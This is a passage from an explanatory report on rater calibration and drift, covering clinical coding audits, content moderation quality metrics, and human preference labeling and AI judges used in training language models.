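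Auditors can share the coders' mistakes, too. *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding* compared a Malaysian teaching hospital's codes with those of an independent senior coder who had more than 30 years of experience and had earlier trained the hospital's coders. If the senior coder had taught them to misread a rule, the recoding would have repeated the mistake. A panel of experts reviewed the new codes, which reduces this risk but may not help when the hospital's coder and the auditor gave the same wrong code.

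### Error rates in published audits

Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite a 2012 systematic review of coding accuracy by Burns and colleagues, along with another study, as evidence that accuracy varies widely, particularly in acute medicine, where the correct diagnosis is often uncertain. Newer results are also hard to generalize from. Albagmi, Alshammari and Srinivasan (2024), in *Impact of Inaccurate Clinical Coding on Financial Outcome*, found the wrong primary diagnosis in 26% of the records they checked at one Saudi hospital, an error rate that would fail the English standard by a wide margin.

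England has the most useful series of official audits. The Audit Commission, which then audited the country's public spending, checked the coding of random samples in four specialties at every trust. According to *Boost for accuracy but coding errors remain*, a report from HFMA, an association of health finance staff, the error rate fell from 16% to 11% in the three years after 2007. Coders may have become more accurate, but doctors may also have written better notes, and hospitals may have concentrated on the specialties that auditors checked.

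In 2012/13, the Audit Commission found that errors changed the price of 8.0% of the inpatient care it sampled. The average net financial error was only 0.3%, because overcharges and undercharges mostly cancelled out. The 8.0% isn't comparable with the figures in the fall from 16% to 11%, because it leaves out the many coding errors that don't affect the price.

The following year's audit cannot extend the series either. CHKS's *The quality of clinical coding in the NHS* (2014) covered 8,990 episodes at 50 trusts, but the auditors chose 40 of them because of poor results in earlier audits. A high error rate in that sample would not mean that coding had deteriorated nationally. A lower rate than before at the 40 trusts would not prove that they had improved, since trusts chosen for unusually bad results tend to do better the next time.

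### Coders before and after training

Lorenzoni (2000), in *Continuous training as a key to increase the accuracy of administrative data*, reports one of the longer studies of coder training. A research hospital in Rome gave its staff continuing training and sent feedback to its departments. Reviewers recoded random samples of discharge records from four periods and counted the cases that moved to a different payment group:

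| Period | Cases that changed payment group |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 1994 | 24.3% |
| First quarter of 1995 | 23.8% |
| September–October 1997 | 5.5% |
| 1999 | 8.3% |

Incomplete reporting of secondary diagnoses, the most common error at the start, fell from 31.8% to 13.1%. However, the hospital had no comparison group, and a new system that paid hospitals according to their codes gave everyone a reason to be more careful. Lorenzoni says the payment system made the improvement easier.

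The rise from 5.5% to 8.3% is consistent with an early decline in accuracy. But if each sample had 200 cases, the difference would be only about one standard error. Training continued throughout, so the rise is not evidence of what happens after training stops. Because the samples were of records, the coders in 1997 and 1999 may have been different people.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a faster change on one London hospital ward. In December 2020, senior doctors and coding auditors reviewed 94 admissions and changed the payment group in 58.5% of them. Coders and junior doctors then attended separate one-hour sessions. In January, the reviewers changed the payment group in 20.5% of 73 admissions. The average price change per patient fell from £1,072 to £312.

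The study cannot separate the effect of training coders from that of training doctors, and the mix of patients may have changed during the pandemic. If the reviewers knew which month's records they were checking, they may also have been less inclined to change the second month's codes. The study has only one month of data after the sessions, so it cannot show whether the improvement lasted.

Two other studies tested coders directly. Kilkenny, Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *Stroke clinical coding education program in Australia and New Zealand*, gave 404 coders the same 12 questions just before and after a 90-minute course. The median score rose from eight to nine. The hardest topic was coding ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery) more specifically, which 30% got right before the course and 39% after. Paydar and Asadi (2021), in *Evaluating the effect of an in-service training workshop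 on ICD-10 coding instructions*, report a much larger gain among 45 coders in Tehran, whose average score on a ten-question test about pregnancy and childbirth codes rose from 3.5 to 8.4.

Neither study retested the coders later, which Kilkenny and colleagues list as a limitation. The tests also measured knowledge, and a coder who knows a rule may still miss the relevant line in a long record. To measure how fast calibration fades, a hospital would have to retest the same coders on notes of constant quality.

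Studies of doctors who do their own billing suggest that training works better for some codes than for others. In *Impact of Coding Curriculum on Dermatology Resident Billing*, errors in procedure codes fell from 21.9% to 3.7% after a course, but accuracy in choosing the level of a visit barely changed, from 44.3% to 44.8%. Choosing the level takes more judgment, which may be why the course made little difference to it.

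Repeated feedback may help with such codes. *Healthcare Provider Feedback Improves Outpatient E/M Billing and Coding in Otolaryngology Clinics* reports that the share of visit codes needing correction fell from 60% to 47% and then 30% over a year in which doctors received regular emails about their errors. Nearly all of the errors had favored a higher charge. The doctors may have learned the rules better or become more cautious once they knew that someone was checking.

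### Quality scores for content moderators

A platform can check its moderators with the same tools an essay-scoring program uses to check its raters. In a calibration session, whoever is responsible for the policy rules on disputed posts. In double review, a second moderator judges a post without seeing the first decision, and a senior colleague settles any disagreement. A moderator's quality score is the share of their audited decisions that the auditor agrees with, so it depends on one person's opinion, as back-rating does.

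Quality scores can also be misleading when most posts are acceptable. If 50 of every 1,000 posts break the rules, a moderator who removes nothing would have a quality score of 95%. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the moderator removed.

The next table shows a hypothetical moderator who becomes more lenient and starts to remove only the most obvious cases.

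| | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed, out of 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Acceptable posts removed, out of 950 | 20 | 0 |
| Quality score | 97% | 97.5% |
| Precision | 67% | 100% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |

The quality score rises slightly even though the moderator now misses 25 rule-breaking posts instead of 10. An auditor who checked only removed posts would find no errors. To detect this kind of drift, a platform has to audit posts that moderators left up, and it needs a large sample because few of those posts break the rules.

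### What platforms publish about accuracy

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation. According to the European Commission, these reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation systems. For human moderators, platforms often report other information, such as how many work in each language. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* compared reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that all of them gave this number but varied considerably in completeness. These counts are useful, but they do not show how accurately moderators apply the policy.

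DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* says that companies' reports rarely include measures such as precision and recall. In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company to publish these measures for both human and automated decisions, but its response was noncommittal. Reports have since become easier to compare because of a common EU format, and the first round in that format was due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

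Even the measured accuracy of an automated system may depend on human raters. If a platform counts an automated removal as wrong whenever a moderator reverses it, the software will look less accurate when moderators are more lenient.

Appeals are another source of evidence. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes. This rate can be much higher than moderators' overall error rate if users appeal mistaken decisions more often than correct ones. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 200 of those removals are mistakes, an error rate of 2%. If users appeal half of the mistaken removals and 1% of the correct ones, there will be 198 appeals, and an appeals body that makes no errors will overturn 51% of them.

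Software may also have made some of the overturned decisions. A change in the reversal rate is poor evidence of drift because it could reflect a change in who appeals. The experts who advised Facebook wanted it to publish reversal rates but said the rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy."

### When the rules change

When an organization changes its criteria, a rater who has not changed can appear to have drifted. Suppose a platform checks its moderators with 100 pre-scored posts, 20 of which contain a kind of insult that the platform banned on March 1. One moderator misses the announcement and another follows the new rule. Both judge 72 of the other 80 posts correctly.

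| | Score against the old answers | Score against the new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator who still applies the old rule | 92% | 72% |
| Moderator who applies the new rule | 72% | 92% |

If the platform updates its answers on March 1, the first moderator's score drops by 20 points overnight, even though they judge posts exactly as before. If the platform fails to update them, the second moderator appears to have become less accurate because they followed instructions. Neither moderator has drifted. The first needs to read the new rule, so general retraining would waste time.

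NHS England's audit rules avoid part of this problem. Auditors use the current audit method, but they judge each code by the national standards that applied when the coder assigned it. A platform could do the same if it recorded which policy version applied to each decision and each pre-scored post.

Rule changes can also distort statistics about the world. American hospitals switched to a version of ICD-10 in October 2015. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of Medicare patients in which the recorded frequency of some illnesses changed suddenly at that point, from an 8.9% fall for irregular heartbeats to a 10.9% rise for psychoses. Patients' health is very unlikely to have changed so abruptly.

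One way to measure the effect of new rules is to code the same records under the old and new rules. Kusnoor and colleagues describe a study that did this with about 1.85 million American deaths from 1996. Coding them under ICD-10 moved Alzheimer's disease into the ten leading causes of death. If 1,000 deaths count toward a cause under the old rules and 1,100 under the new ones, analysts can expect a 10% rise from the rule change alone. A platform could likewise have moderators judge a sample of posts under both policies before switching.

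New rules can also cause real errors while people learn them. Portuguese coders in *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?* recalled a temporary drop in quality after their own switch to new rules. American evidence on accuracy is thin and mostly opinion. In a survey of 38 billing companies, 11 reported better accuracy, seven worse and 14 no change.

Low agreement after a change may therefore mean that raters have not yet calibrated, not that their calibration has faded. In *Field testing a new ICD coding system*, two coders tried out ICD-11, the next version of the classification. After 40 patient charts, their kappa for the main condition was only 0.50. They discussed their differences, consulted experts and continued training until kappa passed 0.8. Measurements that started only then would have missed the learning period.

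Over longer periods, the effects of changes in rules, notes and coders are hard to separate. *Assessing the validity of ICD-10 administrative data in coding comorbidities* compared Canadian hospital codes with nurses' reviews of the same patients' charts. The nurses used the same protocol in 2003, 2015 and 2022 to look for 17 conditions. The two sources' prevalence estimates differed by an average of 2.1% in 2003, 7.6% in 2015 and 6.3% in 2022, but the difference for diabetes stayed between 1.1% and 2.1%.

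A change in which secondary conditions coders must record, or in how doctors document them, seems a more likely cause than general carelessness among coders, which would probably have made the coding of diabetes worse too. The nurses may also have contributed, because reviewers 19 years apart may read the same protocol differently.

Frequent policy changes leave little time to detect real drift between them. Checks on one moderator may take weeks to produce a reliable result, so a platform that changes its policy every two weeks has to combine results from several versions. The safest way is to use posts whose correct answer is the same under every version. In the insults example, both moderators score 90% on the 80 unaffected posts before and after March 1, so a fall on those posts would be a much better sign of drift.

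## Calibration and drift in AI preference labeling

Drift is harder to detect in preference labeling than in content moderation. An auditor can compare a moderator's decision with a written policy, but a labeler who prefers the shorter of two AI responses may not be breaking any rule. AI developers have still borrowed many methods from older rating fields, including paid training, qualifying tests and items that several labelers rate.

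### How developers train and check labelers

Agreement between researchers and labelers was poor in one of the first projects to train a language model on human preferences. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) got their labels through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, whose labelers chose the best of four texts. When the researchers later labeled some items themselves, they made the same choice as a labeler 38% of the time when the task was summarizing Reddit posts and 44% of the time on another task. Random guessing would have produced 25% agreement.

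Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked much more closely with their labelers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few hired labelers and then drafted instructions. During paid training, new labelers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10–20% of each labeler's items came from a shared pool, and the researchers used disagreements on these items as feedback. Labelers could also discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room or during office hours.

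On the comparisons that researchers had labeled most, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Because the researchers disagreed among themselves, labelers could hardly have agreed with them more often. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but some of that agreement probably came from remembering the discussion. Leaving out the labelers with the lowest agreement did not improve the reward model.

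Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the labeling for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They screened applicants partly on how well they agreed with researchers about rankings and about which texts were sensitive, with a flexible cutoff of 75% for both. The screened labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second, unscreened group agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore did not obviously raise agreement, though it was also meant to find people who could recognize and handle sensitive material.

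The best-documented recent datasets come from the chip company NVIDIA. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 American labelers took a training course that ended with a test of 35 responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 labelers from 77 countries and regions, with specialists for science, programming and languages other than English. Three to five people labeled each pair of responses, and each wrote a short justification. They could search the internet but not use AI tools.

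Other studies used less training or looked at agreement before any data cleaning. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 33 students an hour of training and deliberately vague instructions, so that they would interpret "quality" in their own way. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined a dataset in which four people labeled each pair. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) reported agreement before and after removing outlying labels and disputed pairs.

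| Source | Labels compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Trained labelers | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened labelers | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened labelers | 77.3% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Students, with ties allowed | 59% (kappa 0.40) |
| *Diverging Preferences* | Four labelers per pair | QWK 0.268 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Before filtering | QWK 0.489 |
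| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | After filtering | QWK 0.878 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | After filtering | QWK 0.890 |

The percentages and kappas are on different scales. With two equally popular options and no ties, 72% agreement equals a kappa of 0.44, so most of the unfiltered figures are in a similar, moderate range.

The two figures are high in large part because of the filtering. For each pair of responses, the NVIDIA team kept only the three labels that agreed most. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would make the same choice, so keeping the three labels that agree most would give 100% agreement on every pair. Real labels on NVIDIA's six-point scale can still differ in strength after this step, but agreement after filtering is weak evidence that the labelers interpreted the guidelines the same way.

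Filtering may produce better training data, but it can also hide drift. If labelers began to disagree more, the filter would discard more labels and pairs, and agreement among the remaining labels could stay at 0.88. A team that filters should therefore keep a weekly record of agreement before filtering and the share of pairs it discards.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical commercial labeling contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the first weeks used for calibration. Buyers expect to throw away more of the early data because of quality problems, which makes sense if preference labelers, like the classroom observers, change most in their first days. Lambert also writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so outsiders know little about how the leading developers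 check their labelers.

### Labelers who see the same pair again

The most direct way to look for drift is to show a labeler the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

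| First choice | Same response preferred again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The sample is small. If the comparisons are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from about 57% to 79%, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. The result shows inconsistency, and it would be evidence of drift only if the changes had a common direction, such as toward shorter answers.

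Even so, the retest helps interpret agreement between labelers. Suppose everyone has a fixed preference for each pair but reports the wrong one 20% of the time. A labeler would then repeat a choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which matches the observed rate. Two labelers with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time. An agreement rate of around 70% may therefore reflect careless or uncertain answers more than differences in what people want.

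Some repeated ratings are much more erratic. PRISM is a public dataset in which about 1,500 people scored AI responses from 0 to 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that one person in it gave the same exchange, "Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100. The paper examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 of them as cases where the person had no real preference to report. Because the cases were chosen for their inconsistency, they do not show how common it is.

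Raters seem to answer more consistently when the question is more clearly defined. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. But agreement within one point is a lenient standard, and similarity is easier to define than quality.

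A team that has raters label items twice can also miss drift if it counts only how many labels changed. In the study of research papers, the rater whose threshold seems to have moved changed 13 of 80 repeated labels, while the steadier rater changed 19.

### The missing long-run study

No published study seems to follow the same preference labelers over months and report how their choices change, partly because datasets rarely contain the information needed to reconstruct drift afterward. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that the most widely used datasets lack repeated items or information about time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that datasets do not reliably identify labelers and usually leave out how long they had been working and what they had seen before.

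The closest long record comes from classifying tweets by sentiment. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, between March and May. After two rounds of training with discussion, their agreement was very high in the first batch, with a kappa of 0.92, but fell to 0.60 by the seventh. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. In later batches, two of the students more often gave the same label many times in a row, which may be a sign of inattention.

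Agreement was much higher on tweets the students labeled at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three labeled within one minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that end-of-term pressure spread the later work over more days. But because the students tended to label early batches close together and late batches far apart, the effect of timing is hard to separate from a general decline. The tweets labeled within the same minute also suggest that the students sometimes worked side by side, where they could have influenced each other even without seeing each other's labels. The study had no consensus labels, so it cannot show which students changed.

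In a larger study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and personal. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation. At first, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Ratings of helpfulness showed no such change.

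Labelers might likewise tire of warmth after seeing hundreds of friendly responses, while still judging helpfulness as they did before. Kirk and colleagues' study makes this drift plausible but did not measure it in preference labeling. Its participants were not paid labelers, and each rated one model instead of choosing between two responses.

### Why severity cancels out

Severity, the kind of drift that most worries essay-scoring programs, has no effect on a simple choice between two responses. Suppose a labeler thinks that response A has quality qA and response B has quality qB, but is harsh and marks everything down by s. The difference between them is:

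(qA − s) − (qB − s) = qA − qB

When a labeler chooses between two responses, their severity cancels out as long as it affects both equally, even if it is large or changes from one pair to the next. A team that collects only choices therefore doesn't need a Rasch model to correct for each labeler's severity.

Severity matters again when labelers can reject both responses. NVIDIA's labelers could mark "Neither response is valid," and for HelpSteer3-Preference the team removed any pair that even one labeler marked this way. If five labelers reviewed every pair and each independently rejected 2%, the team would lose about 10% of its pairs. If one of the five became harsher and rejected 10%, the loss would rise to about 17%, and the lost pairs would probably be those with the weakest responses.

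Severity also matters when labelers give scores. In PRISM, one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, corrects for this with a formula for each person:

person's score = α × reward model's score + β

β is the person's offset, which raises or lowers all their scores. α is the slope, which describes how much of the scale they use. A person with a slope of 2 gives scores that are twice as far apart as those of a person with a slope of 1.

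Estimates from a few scores are unreliable, so PEBS moves each one toward the average for everyone. The weight on a person's own data is:

weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of people's true offsets, and V is the error variance of this person's estimated offset. Suppose true offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points (τ² = 100), and the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of 24 points. For someone with six scores, V is 24²/6 = 96 and the weight is about 0.51. If this person seems 20 points more generous than average, the method corrects for about 10 points. With 60 scores, the weight would be about 0.91 and the correction about 18 points.

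Raj tested the method on 1,394 people in PRISM. With one formula for everybody, the typical error in predicting unseen scores was 25.52 points. The method reduced it to 23.33 points, or by 8.58%. Fitting each person separately, without moving the estimates toward the average, reduced the error by only 7.02%. The method also reduced error by 9.66% on a set of harm ratings, but in another test it worsened predictions for two of three reward models built on Llama-type language models.

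The reward model picked the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs both before and after the correction. This percentage stayed the same because the offset cancels and a positive slope cannot change which response scores higher. The slope does affect the size of the gap between the two scores, so the correction can still matter for training methods that use the gap.

PEBS does not measure drift. Like the basic Rasch model, it treats each person as constant for the whole period, so someone who became 10 points harsher halfway through would get a correction about 5 points wrong in each half.

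### What can still drift

A labeler who compares two responses has to weigh several criteria, and the weights may change. Suppose response A scores 2 on accuracy and 1 on length, and response B scores 1 and 3. The weight on accuracy is 1. The standard model of pairwise choice, which reward models also use, converts the difference in total quality into a probability:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(qA − qB))

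| Weight on length | Total for A | Total for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.3 | 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 | 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8 | 45% |

The labeler still values accuracy as much as before and has not become harsher or less careful, but now usually chooses the less accurate response. A reward model trained on the later labels would learn to favor longer answers.

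If all the labelers changed in this way, agreement between two labelers would be 52% before and 50.5% after, so an agreement check would not reveal the change. Collecting more labels per pair would make the result worse. With a majority vote of three labelers, A's chance of winning would fall from 65% to 43%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes the same general point about stress, hypothesizing that it might shift the judgments of many labelers who work under the same conditions, but reports no measurements of such a shift.

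To detect a change in weights, a team needs pairs in which the criteria conflict. Two responses of equal length would not reveal a change in the weight on length, because that weight would cancel as severity does. With 200 pairs like the example each month, the fall from 60% to 45% would be about three standard errors. For ordinary pairs, a team could fit a logistic regression each month to predict choices from differences in length, accuracy and other features, then compare the weights. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits a model of this kind with features such as relevance and format, though not to study drift. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes reward models that combine shared features differently for each person. A team could also detect changes in weights by refitting these models over time.

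Labelers' threshold for calling a tie may also change. Suppose A is better by 0.4 on the same scale, and each labeler needs a certain margin before choosing a side. The next table uses a version of the choice model that subtracts this margin from each side's advantage.

| | Small margin (0.2) | Large margin (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 55% | 40% |
| Choose B | 35% | 23% |
| Call a tie | 10% | 37% |
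| Two labelers give the same answer | 44% | 35% |
| Two labelers do not choose opposite sides | 61% | 81% |

As the labelers become more cautious, exact agreement falls but direct contradictions also become rarer, so a team could report either a decline or an improvement, depending on which figure it watched. The two measures can also be far apart in real data, as in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared AI-generated research ideas. Two people gave exactly the same answer 44% of the time, but they chose opposite sides only 10% of the time.

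Some projects do not allow ties. HelpSteer2-Preference left out the option so that labelers would look harder for small differences. This removes drift in the tie threshold, but labelers who see no difference must still choose a response, and small habits may determine which one they choose.

Raters can also differ in how strongly they state a preference. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI supplied most of the English-language labels, and its raters often marked one response as "better." The company Translated supplied the labels in other languages, which more often fell near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train raters differently, but the prompts also differed. If a developer switched companies partway through a project, the change in preference strength could look like drift.

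Some labelers favor a response because of its position. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%, but stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses. Dsouza and Kovatchev could partly separate position bias from quality because people also rated the responses individually. The first response won more often, 43% to 37%, but the first responses also got higher individual ratings, so they probably were better. If a team randomizes the order of every pair, a change over time in how often the first response wins suggests that the labelers' behavior has changed. With 1,000 pairs a week, the standard error of that share is only about 1.6 percentage points.

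Finally, labelers may become less careful. Obvious attention checks are good at catching people who have stopped reading, but they can miss a gradual decline. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* describes a person classifying images who was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then deteriorated sharply and passed only 6 of 10 attention checks. Another person passed 8 of 10 but still became less accurate for part of the session. Comparing two similar responses takes much more concentration than classifying a clear photograph, so a labeler could pass every easy check and still skim the difficult pairs.

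### Anchor pairs that go out of date

In preference labeling, the equivalent of an anchor example is an anchor pair, which consists of two responses, an agreed choice between them, and the reason for that choice. Developers can use anchor pairs to train labelers or mix them unmarked into ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how such items can encourage labelers to work carefully.

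Even good anchor pairs become outdated quickly because their responses come from models that developers soon replace. Wang and colleagues describe the models that produced the responses in some 2022 and 2023 datasets as relatively weak by May 2025. A labeler may easily reject an old response that invents a fact in its first sentence but struggle to choose between two polished new ones. Lambert explains that developers want labels on responses from the model they are currently training or a closely related one, so the responses in labelers' routine work change with every new version.

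Tests for reward models have become less useful in the same way. By 2025, the best reward models scored more than 95% on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known answers, so the test could barely distinguish between them. Anchor pairs have the same problem when every labeler on a team passes them.

Better models can also lower agreement among labelers by producing outputs that are harder to compare. In the project by Stiennon and colleagues, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Suppose a team agrees on 65% of difficult pairs and 85% of easy ones. If the share of difficult pairs rises from 20% to 60%, overall agreement falls from 81% to 73%, although the labelers have not changed. Old anchor pairs help identify the cause because their difficulty is fixed. If agreement on them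 holds steady while agreement on new pairs falls, harder material is a more likely cause than labeler drift.

As in essay scoring, old pairs are better for measuring change and new ones are better for training. A team that introduces a new set should keep using the old one alongside it for a while. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a lower score comes from the labelers or from harder pairs.

Guidelines also change. Ouyang and colleagues revised theirs throughout the project. They told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so a labeler who followed both sets of instructions would have reversed some choices. As with changes in moderation policy, a team can avoid mistaking these reversals for drift by recording which guideline applied to each label. *The Annotator Calibration Gap*, a practitioner's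 blog post on tianpan.co, suggests reviewing agreed labels every quarter and treating a changed label as a new version of the rubric, which would keep scores from before and after the change separate.

When a pair has no correct answer, the original split in labelers' choices can still serve as a reference for detecting drift. If 100 labelers divided 70 to 30 in January and 100 divided 50 to 50 in June, the change would be about three standard errors. But the two groups have to be similar. If the team hired people from another country in the spring, it may have measured a difference between populations rather than drift. Having the same labelers judge the pair again avoids this problem, although some may remember the pair.

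### Mistakes and real differences in values

Low agreement may mean that labelers have misread the guidelines. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each labeler could apply their own meaning consistently, so showing them the same pairs again would not reveal the problem. If the developer wanted only one of these meanings, calibrating labelers to use it improves the data.

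Other disagreements are about what people want. Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one. If trainers calibrate every labeler to treat short answers as correct, the labels will be unanimous, but the data will no longer show that 40% of users prefer detail. In the ChatGPT study, people judged answers that used their own personal details, and no panel of experts could have set a consensus score for whether someone else finds such an answer intrusive.

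Filtering, like calibration, can remove sincere disagreement. HelpSteer2-Preference excluded 10% of tasks because the labels were too far apart and another 22% because the average showed no clear preference. The paper's reason is that such pairs add noise to training. They often do, but they may also be the pairs on which people most sincerely disagree.

Removing inconsistent labelers can also change whose views the labels reflect. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the labelers rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The new majority may be more accurate because careless answers are gone, but it also reflects the views of a stricter group. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* leaves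 open whether such filtering improves the final model.

Keeping disagreement in the data helps only if the training method uses it. An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, so a 60–40 split in favor of the short answer gives it only a modestly higher score. A system trained to earn the highest score could still give short answers to everyone. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training several reward models whose combined votes match the split among people, and proves that a small set of them can represent diverse preferences accurately. A developer using a single reward model loses less by calibrating raters toward one answer, because that model would have hidden most of the disagreement anyway.

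Repeated pairs can help separate noise from lasting differences between labelers. If labelers match their own earlier choices 85% of the time but match other people's only 65%, they differ in some stable way. The team can then ask for their reasons, clarify the guideline and test them on new pairs. Labelers who had misread the guideline will probably change their choices, but a labeler who understands it and still prefers the detailed answer has not made a mistake.

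A reasonable way to handle the dispute is to calibrate labelers differently depending on the question. The guideline or the facts can settle some questions, such as whether a response is in the requested language or contains a false claim. Wang and colleagues, for example, told labelers to penalize responses in the wrong language. For these questions, a team can use consensus scores, hidden pairs and retraining, much as an essay-scoring program does. For open questions about tone or length, the team can check that labelers understood the question, read both responses and give fairly stable answers, without requiring them to agree. This resembles the aim of shared reasoning in clinical exams.

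This works only if the labeler's screen separates the two kinds of question. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers answered yes-or-no questions about each output, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice, before ranking the outputs overall. A team could hold labelers to a standard on the yes-or-no questions and give them more freedom in the final ranking.

Many judgments, however, mix the two kinds. The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation usually put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. But labelers were to prefer the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject. Calibration can teach labelers this rule, but they may still reasonably disagree about what counts as "slightly." How much of that disagreement to remove is a choice about values, and the developer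 makes it even when nobody writes it down.

### AI judges as a reference

Many teams now use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two responses. If a team keeps the same model, instructions and settings, the judge is not affected by fatigue or by discussion with colleagues, so it could serve as a fixed reference. A labeler who agrees with the judge on 70% of pairs in January and 60% in June may have drifted, provided the pairs are equally difficult and similar in content.

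For this purpose, the judge can make errors as long as it makes the same ones each time. This matters because AI judges can be poor at predicting what people want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a judge without special training correctly predicted users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, even though it could see their personal information. It also favored personalized answers much more often than users did. If labelers drifted toward this judge's preferences, their labels would reflect users' preferences less accurately.

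Consistency is also easy to mistake for accuracy. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two AI judges with nine people whose scores correlated at 0.967 on average. Human inconsistency would therefore be unlikely to explain a large disagreement between a judge and the group. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges gave exactly the same answer 82% of the time, compared with 44% for two people. Models that learned from similar data may share the same preferences and mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

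Judges can also have a position bias. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found a bias of between 25% and 75% for judges such as GPT-4, far more than in their human data. *Distill, Debate, Discover* reduced this bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and combining the results.

When a team checks labelers against an AI judge, a model update can change the standard they are measured against. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), different AI judges agreed on 78% of choices, with a kappa of only 0.39. Suppose a team replaces its judge with one that makes a different choice on 22% of pairs. A labeler who agreed with the old judge 70% of the time could agree with the new one anywhere from 48% to 92% of the time without labeling any differently. The team might retrain someone whose judgment was steady, or miss real drift because the labeler's new choices happen to match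 the new judge's.

A company can change the model behind a product name without changing the name, so a team using that model as a judge may not notice the update. Recording the exact version helps, but the company may later withdraw that version. A team can keep a model with downloadable weights indefinitely. Before replacing any judge, the team should run the old and new ones on the same stored pairs, as statisticians did when they coded the same American deaths under two versions of the ICD. If the new judge favors the longer response 8 percentage points more often on those pairs, the team should expect a similar change in later comparisons.

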